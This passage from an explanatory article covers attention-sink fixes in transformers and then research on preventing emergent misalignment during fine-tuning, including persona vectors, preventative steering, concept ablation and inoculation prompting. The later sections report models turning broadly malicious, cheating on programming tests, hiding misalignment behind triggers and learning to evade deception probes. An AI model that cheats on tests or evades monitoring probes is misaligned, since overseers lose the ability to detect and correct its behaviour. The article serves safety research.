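If $b = 4$, the four irrelevant tokens get 0.017 each, as before, but the remaining 0.93 isn't assigned to any token. The weights no longer have to add up to 1, and no real token has to act as a sink. Half of the layers in these models can only attend to a window of 128 tokens, so they soon can't attend to the start of the text.

OpenAI gave no results for the term on its own, but Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) does. Xiaomi trained versions of a model with 32 billion parameters, either with full attention in every layer or with a mixture of full-attention layers and 128-token windows:

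| | MMLU | Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 57.3 | 54.7 | 34.2 |
| Windows, no sink term | 54.9 | 52.4 | 36.9 |
| Windows, with sink term | 58.3 | 56.1 | 36.9 |

The sink term more than made up for the loss on the first two tests and made no difference on the third. The loss without it was small compared with the collapse that Xiao and colleagues saw, presumably because these models had windows throughout training and could adapt to them. Xiaomi did not report a model with full attention and a sink term, so its results don't show whether the term helps when the first token is always available.

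### A gate on each head

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, leave the softmax alone and change what happens after it. Most of them work on Alibaba's Qwen models. They multiply each number in a head's output $y$ by a gate between 0 and 1, which depends on the current token's activations $x$:

$$y' = y \odot \sigma(Wx), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

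Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If an entry of $Wx$ is −4, only 1.8 per cent of the corresponding output gets through. A head can therefore contribute nothing wherever its attention goes. Qiu and colleagues compared about 30 variants, mainly in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters. The last column below is the largest activation in each layer, averaged over the layers:

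| | Perplexity | Attention on first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.03 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Gate on the head's output | 5.76 | 4.8% | 94 |
| Gate on what the head copies from each token | 5.82 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Output gate that can't go below 0.5 | 5.90 | 45.1% | 892 |

The output gate also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, doubling the learning rate worsened the perplexity from 7.42 to 9.20 without the gate, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with it. In a longer run at the higher rate, training diverged without the gate but not with it. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the gate helps because smaller activations cause smaller rounding errors. The 16-bit format they used rounds numbers near 1,053 to the nearest multiple of 8, but numbers near 94 to the nearest half.

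The gate had a larger effect on long inputs, but only after the models' range was stretched. After training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, models with and without the gate scored about the same at that length on RULER, a test of long-text skills (79.8 and 79.5). Qiu and colleagues then used a standard method to stretch the models' range to 128,000 tokens without further training. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Even at 32,000 tokens, the ordinary model's score fell to 37.9, while the gated model's fell to 72.9. This suggests that the gate mainly protects a model from damage caused by the stretching. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt badly when stretching changes how the model represents positions, but say they have no rigorous explanation.

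Removing the sink isn't the main reason perplexity fell. The gate on copied information gave more than three-quarters of the improvement while nearly a third of the attention stayed on the first token. The gate that couldn't go below 0.5 gave almost half of the improvement and left the sink nearly intact. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's position between two matrix multiplications, which without the gate would amount to a single, more limited one.

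### What 2026 models use

Several large open models include one of these changes. Xiaomi put the sink term into MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the same term and notes that it allows a head's total attention to be close to 0. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has the output gate in the quarter of its layers that use full attention, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

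*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test of the sink term on a pilot model with 10 billion parameters. The term absorbed a lot of attention in some heads, but others continued to use the first token. MiniMax left the term out because it brought no consistent gain. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that gates also have a drawback, since the extra matrix takes up memory during training.

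Ordinary sinks also remain common. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured ten models that answer questions about images. In those with full attention in every layer, a single text token received 62 to 77 per cent of the question's attention, except in one model, where the figure was 49 per cent.

### Idle heads or too much mixing

Xiao and colleagues explain a sink as a place to put unneeded attention, which lets a head do nothing. Barbero and colleagues argue that so many heads do nothing because this stops tokens from becoming too similar. Attention averages information across tokens, and a deep model does this many times. In a toy model where each layer moves every token 25 per cent of the way towards the average, 50 layers reduce the difference between two tokens to less than a millionth of its original size. If each layer moves them only 1.7 per cent of the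 way, 42 per cent of the difference remains.

They tested this by changing one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change affected the representations of other tokens much more when they removed the start marker, which also removed the sink. But removing the marker can break a model, which weakens this evidence. In small models that Barbero and colleagues had trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

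Their other evidence is that sinks become more common where over-mixing should be a greater danger. Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80 per cent of their attention rose from 46 per cent in the model with 8 billion parameters to 78 per cent in the one with 405 billion. But the simpler explanation also fits these results. A longer text contains more irrelevant tokens, and a larger model may have more specialised heads that are rarely needed.

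The two explanations are compatible, and the fixes work under either. A head that adds nothing to the residual stream is idle and also mixes nothing, whether through a sink, a learned term or a closed gate. Engineers only needed to know that softmax weights sum to 1 and that models use the first token to get around this. Xiaomi acknowledges that the theory of sinks is unsettled and justifies the learned term by its test scores.

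Suppressing massive activations does not always eliminate attention sinks. The gate on copied information cut these activations by almost nine-tenths but left much of the sink in place, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites another modification that suppresses them while sinks persist. A theory that sinks require massive activations could have misled researchers into thinking that removing them would eliminate sinks.

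Sinks can also be useful. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that weakening sinks moderately improved results but removing them completely made performance worse. Qiu and colleagues' models did well with almost no sink, probably because they were trained from the start with a gate that could replace it.

The finding contributed more to some fixes than to others. Xiao and colleagues discovered the streaming method by looking at where heads attend, and OpenAI's sink term follows the same idea. Gates have been common in neural networks since the 1990s, and Qiu and colleagues became interested in them because a gate had improved another design more than expected. Their measurements of sinks helped explain why the output gate worked better than the others, but they had to train the variants to learn which was best.

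## Correcting training with partial knowledge of a model's internals

Engineers can also use partial knowledge of a network to control what it learns, without changing its architecture. This is useful because fine-tuning a model on new data can change behaviour that seems unrelated to those data.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers to coding requests that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the models also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is known as emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it in GPT-4.1 even with harmless data that expressed only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

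A model can fit the insecure code by learning only to write such code, or by becoming an assistant that harms its users. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the second, broader change takes smaller adjustments to the weights and is more stable. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), different datasets also lead to similar directions in the activations, and a single direction is enough to produce or remove the behaviour. An engineer might therefore be able to prevent the broader change by working on one direction, without knowing what the rest of the model does.

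In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits such as malice. To find one, a researcher has the model answer the same questions under two opposite instructions, to be evil and to be helpful. A language model scores the answers, and the researcher keeps only those where both instructions worked. The vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of answers:

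$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{evil}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{helpful}})$$

Both sets of answers are to the same questions, so most of what is specific to a question cancels out. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used five pairs of instructions and 50 questions, with ten answers to each question under each instruction. Computing the vector took less than an hour on one graphics processor for the models that Kaczér and colleagues tested.

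Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the vector for malice is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The activation (4, 3) then has a reading of 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 along the vector. Chen and colleagues checked data before fine-tuning by comparing the reading on an answer in the dataset with the reading on the model's own answer to the same question. If the dataset's answer gives 9.8 and the model's own gives 4.8, training on that answer will probably make the model more malicious, so an engineer can remove the example.

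Removing the example is no help if the engineer needs it for something else it teaches. Preventative steering keeps the data and adds the vector to the activations during training:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

With $\alpha = 5$, the activation (4, 3) becomes (7, 7), which has a reading of 9.8. If that reading fits the data best, changing the weights to raise it would not improve the fit. After training, the engineer removes the vector and the reading drops back to 4.8. If a reading of 7 fit the data best instead, training would have to reduce the weights' contribution from 4.8 to 2, and the finished model would be less malicious by this measure than the original.

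### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues also introduced in 2025, deletes the unwanted direction during training. The researcher first fine-tunes a model normally, compares its activations with those of the original model, and finds the main directions of change with either a statistical method called principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and picks out those directions that represent the unwanted concept.

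The researcher then fine-tunes the original model again, this time removing the chosen directions from its activations. If the columns of $Q$ are these directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the projection is

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^{\top}h$$

With the single direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (4, 3) becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}4\\3\end{pmatrix} - 4.8\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.12\\-0.84\end{pmatrix}$$

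The reading along the unwanted direction is now 0. If training raised the reading before the projection by 2, the activation there would be (5.2, 4.6), but the projection would again give (1.12, −0.84). Later layers would receive the same input, so the change doesn't affect the loss and gradient descent doesn't push the weights toward it. The finished model runs without the projection.

The method can also remove useful information. If a later layer uses the first number, it now gets 1.12 instead of 4, because the direction it uses overlaps with the unwanted one.

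### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is similar to preventative steering, but it uses an instruction instead of a vector. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. They began every training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When they left the instruction out after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the one about odd tastes, and the models still learned the narrow habits in the data.

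Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. To test this, they taught a smaller model an invented association, such as "Alice writes in capitals". A prompt that relied on the association worked only after the model had learned it. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Nevan Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that a prompt works better the more strongly it brings out the trait before training.

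The method relies on a regularity in the model's behaviour and doesn't require inspecting activations, so customers can use it on models whose weights they can't see.

### Results and costs

Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering and inoculation prompting on a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers to general questions 0.08 per cent of the time. These are the averages afterwards:

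| Training method | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, questions like the training data | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Selected harmless examples mixed in | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The third column measures how well the model learned what the data taught, so higher is better in that column. Preventative steering almost eliminated the broad misalignment but also interfered with learning the narrow lesson, especially in law and security. Inoculation prompting worked poorly in this model and better in one with 32 billion parameters. Each score behind these averages comes from a single training run.

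The last method adds 5 per cent more data, chosen from examples to which misaligned models assign much lower probability than an aligned model does. It requires only the probabilities that models assign to answers, and it worked about as well as steering without the same loss of learning.

Preventative steering did not impair learning on two harmless tasks, one with redefined arithmetic symbols and one with questions in Faroese. But it interfered badly with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Ordinary training raised a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66 to 91 per cent. With the malice vector added at $\alpha = 1$, accuracy stayed at 66 per cent, and at $\alpha = 5$ it fell to 38. One likely reason is that the model had to learn from answers it had written under the vector's influence. Inoculation prompting did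 not cause this loss of accuracy.

Riché and colleagues compared these methods with CAFT in nine experiments, covering five families of models. Each dataset taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. One contained reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the model was meant to learn French without becoming misaligned. On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered better trade-offs than CAFT, but the uncertainty was large. The comparison may also be unfair to CAFT. They took its directions from a model trained on separate data, which the original method does not do, and in four experiments they reported the best of three versions of the other two methods.

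### What the internals add

Looking inside the model should help most when no prompt can bring out the unwanted trait. Riché and colleagues set up three such cases: a cipher the model didn't know, hate speech that it refused to write, and flattery in a model that followed instructions unreliably. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods. CAFT was slightly better, and preventative steering worked in two of the three cases.

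Their own method did well in all three cases, although it only partly suppressed the flattery. They train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to show the unwanted trait. They then freeze this adapter, attach it to the model, train a second adapter on the real data, and discard the first. This requires access to the model's weights, but nobody has to interpret an activation or choose a direction. Much of the advantage over prompting therefore seems to come from being able to modify the model, whether or not anyone understands its parts.

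Another weakness of prompts is that they may only appear to remove the unwanted trait. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could still act misaligned when a new prompt resembled the one used in training, even if the new prompt had the opposite meaning. Diluting bad data with good data also hid misalignment without removing it. When nine-tenths of the training examples were insecure code and the rest harmless chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in the standard test, but 25 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

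Riché and colleagues found far fewer of these hidden triggers with their simplest adapter. They argue that a prompt can't easily restore something engineers have removed from the model. The same reasoning could apply to a steering vector, but a prompt might still push the activations in the vector's direction.

Internal methods have a clearer advantage before training starts, since a persona vector can be used to find examples likely to cause unwanted behaviour. Goodfire, an interpretability company, says in *Predictive Data Debugging* that it can predict which behaviours a dataset of human preferences will strengthen or weaken, and trace them to the responsible examples.

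### Choosing what a model learns from each example

Goodfire wants to use interpretability throughout training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model that learns from maths solutions written in pirate speech, and so gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire multiplies the gradient by the direction of each sparse feature to estimate how much the update would change that feature. It hopes to let engineers keep the improvement in maths without the pirate speech.

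Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the model learns another way to express the same thing. Goodfire concludes that interventions shouldn't work against gradient descent. It names CAFT and preventative steering among its inspirations.

*It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, by a co-author of the CAFT paper, explains that an intervention has a chance of working if the model has an acceptable alternative way to do well, because the intervention then only has to make that alternative easier. Insecure code offers one, since the model can learn the coding habit without the malice. If the model can do well only by getting round the intervention, training will keep pushing it to do so. This is the case when every training example is in pirate speech, because the model can't fit the data without speaking that way.

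Goodfire's first demonstration aimed to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model makes up. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's activations to detect these claims and to grade the model's attempts to withdraw or correct them. They then used the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The trained model was 58 per cent less likely to hallucinate, but this figure includes the effect of using the probes while the model was answering.

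### When a measurement becomes a target

Many safety researchers object to this kind of training because a model rewarded for a low reading on a detector may keep the unwanted behaviour in a form the detector misses, instead of losing it. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 version of the objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training the most forbidden technique.

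Researchers would also lose a way to check the finished model. Anthropic would have learned much less from its check of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, if it had already trained the model against the direction it subtracted.

Preventative steering and CAFT are less vulnerable to the objection than rewards from probes. Neither puts a detector's reading into the loss, so training doesn't directly reward the model for a low reading. CAFT may still lead the model to represent the concept in directions that the projection doesn't cover. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* questions whether choosing among the parts of an update avoids the problem. Some critics reply that this would help only if researchers could interpret every part, because otherwise the unwanted lesson would end up in the parts they don't understand. This worry is reasonable because sparse features miss much of a model's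 activations.

The evidence on using probes in training is mixed. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review from 2026, describes experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues on programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Some models learned to cheat in ways that the probe missed. But if the penalties for triggering the probe and for drifting away from the original model were both high enough, training usually produced honest models that passed as many tests as models with no incentive to cheat.

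Taufeeque and colleagues also found that probes can stop working when nobody trains against them. After ordinary reinforcement learning, general-purpose deception probes fell from a score of about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A new probe trained on examples of this particular kind of cheating scored 1.00, so the activations still contained the information, but in a different direction from those the old probes measured.

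In another study, Gupta and Jenner deliberately rewarded models for harmful answers that a probe failed to detect, and the models learned to evade some kinds of probe. The review suggests that the outcome depends on whether the model can easily earn a high reward honestly. In the work on hallucinations, the model can do this by stating what it knows and admitting what it doesn't. Prasad and colleagues also ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so changes in the trained model's activations couldn't affect its reward. After training, the probes still detected hallucinations in the trained model.

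One way to keep the final test reliable is to leave some tools out of training. Goodfire proposes using faster tools for training and slower, more thorough ones for testing, but admits that both may share assumptions and so fail together. The CAFT co-author is more worried about probes that engineers keep retraining as the model changes, since this could teach the model to avoid representations that any probe can read. The co-author also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test.

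The CAFT co-author also expected frontier companies to avoid such methods in the near future, because their training software is complicated and mistakes are expensive. A commenter on the post estimated that adding a probe would take a few days. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) notes that companies publish little about how they shape a model's character. Anthropic has reported using inoculation prompting in production training. According to Riché and colleagues, this reduced by 75 to 90 per cent the misalignment that models developed from learning to cheat.
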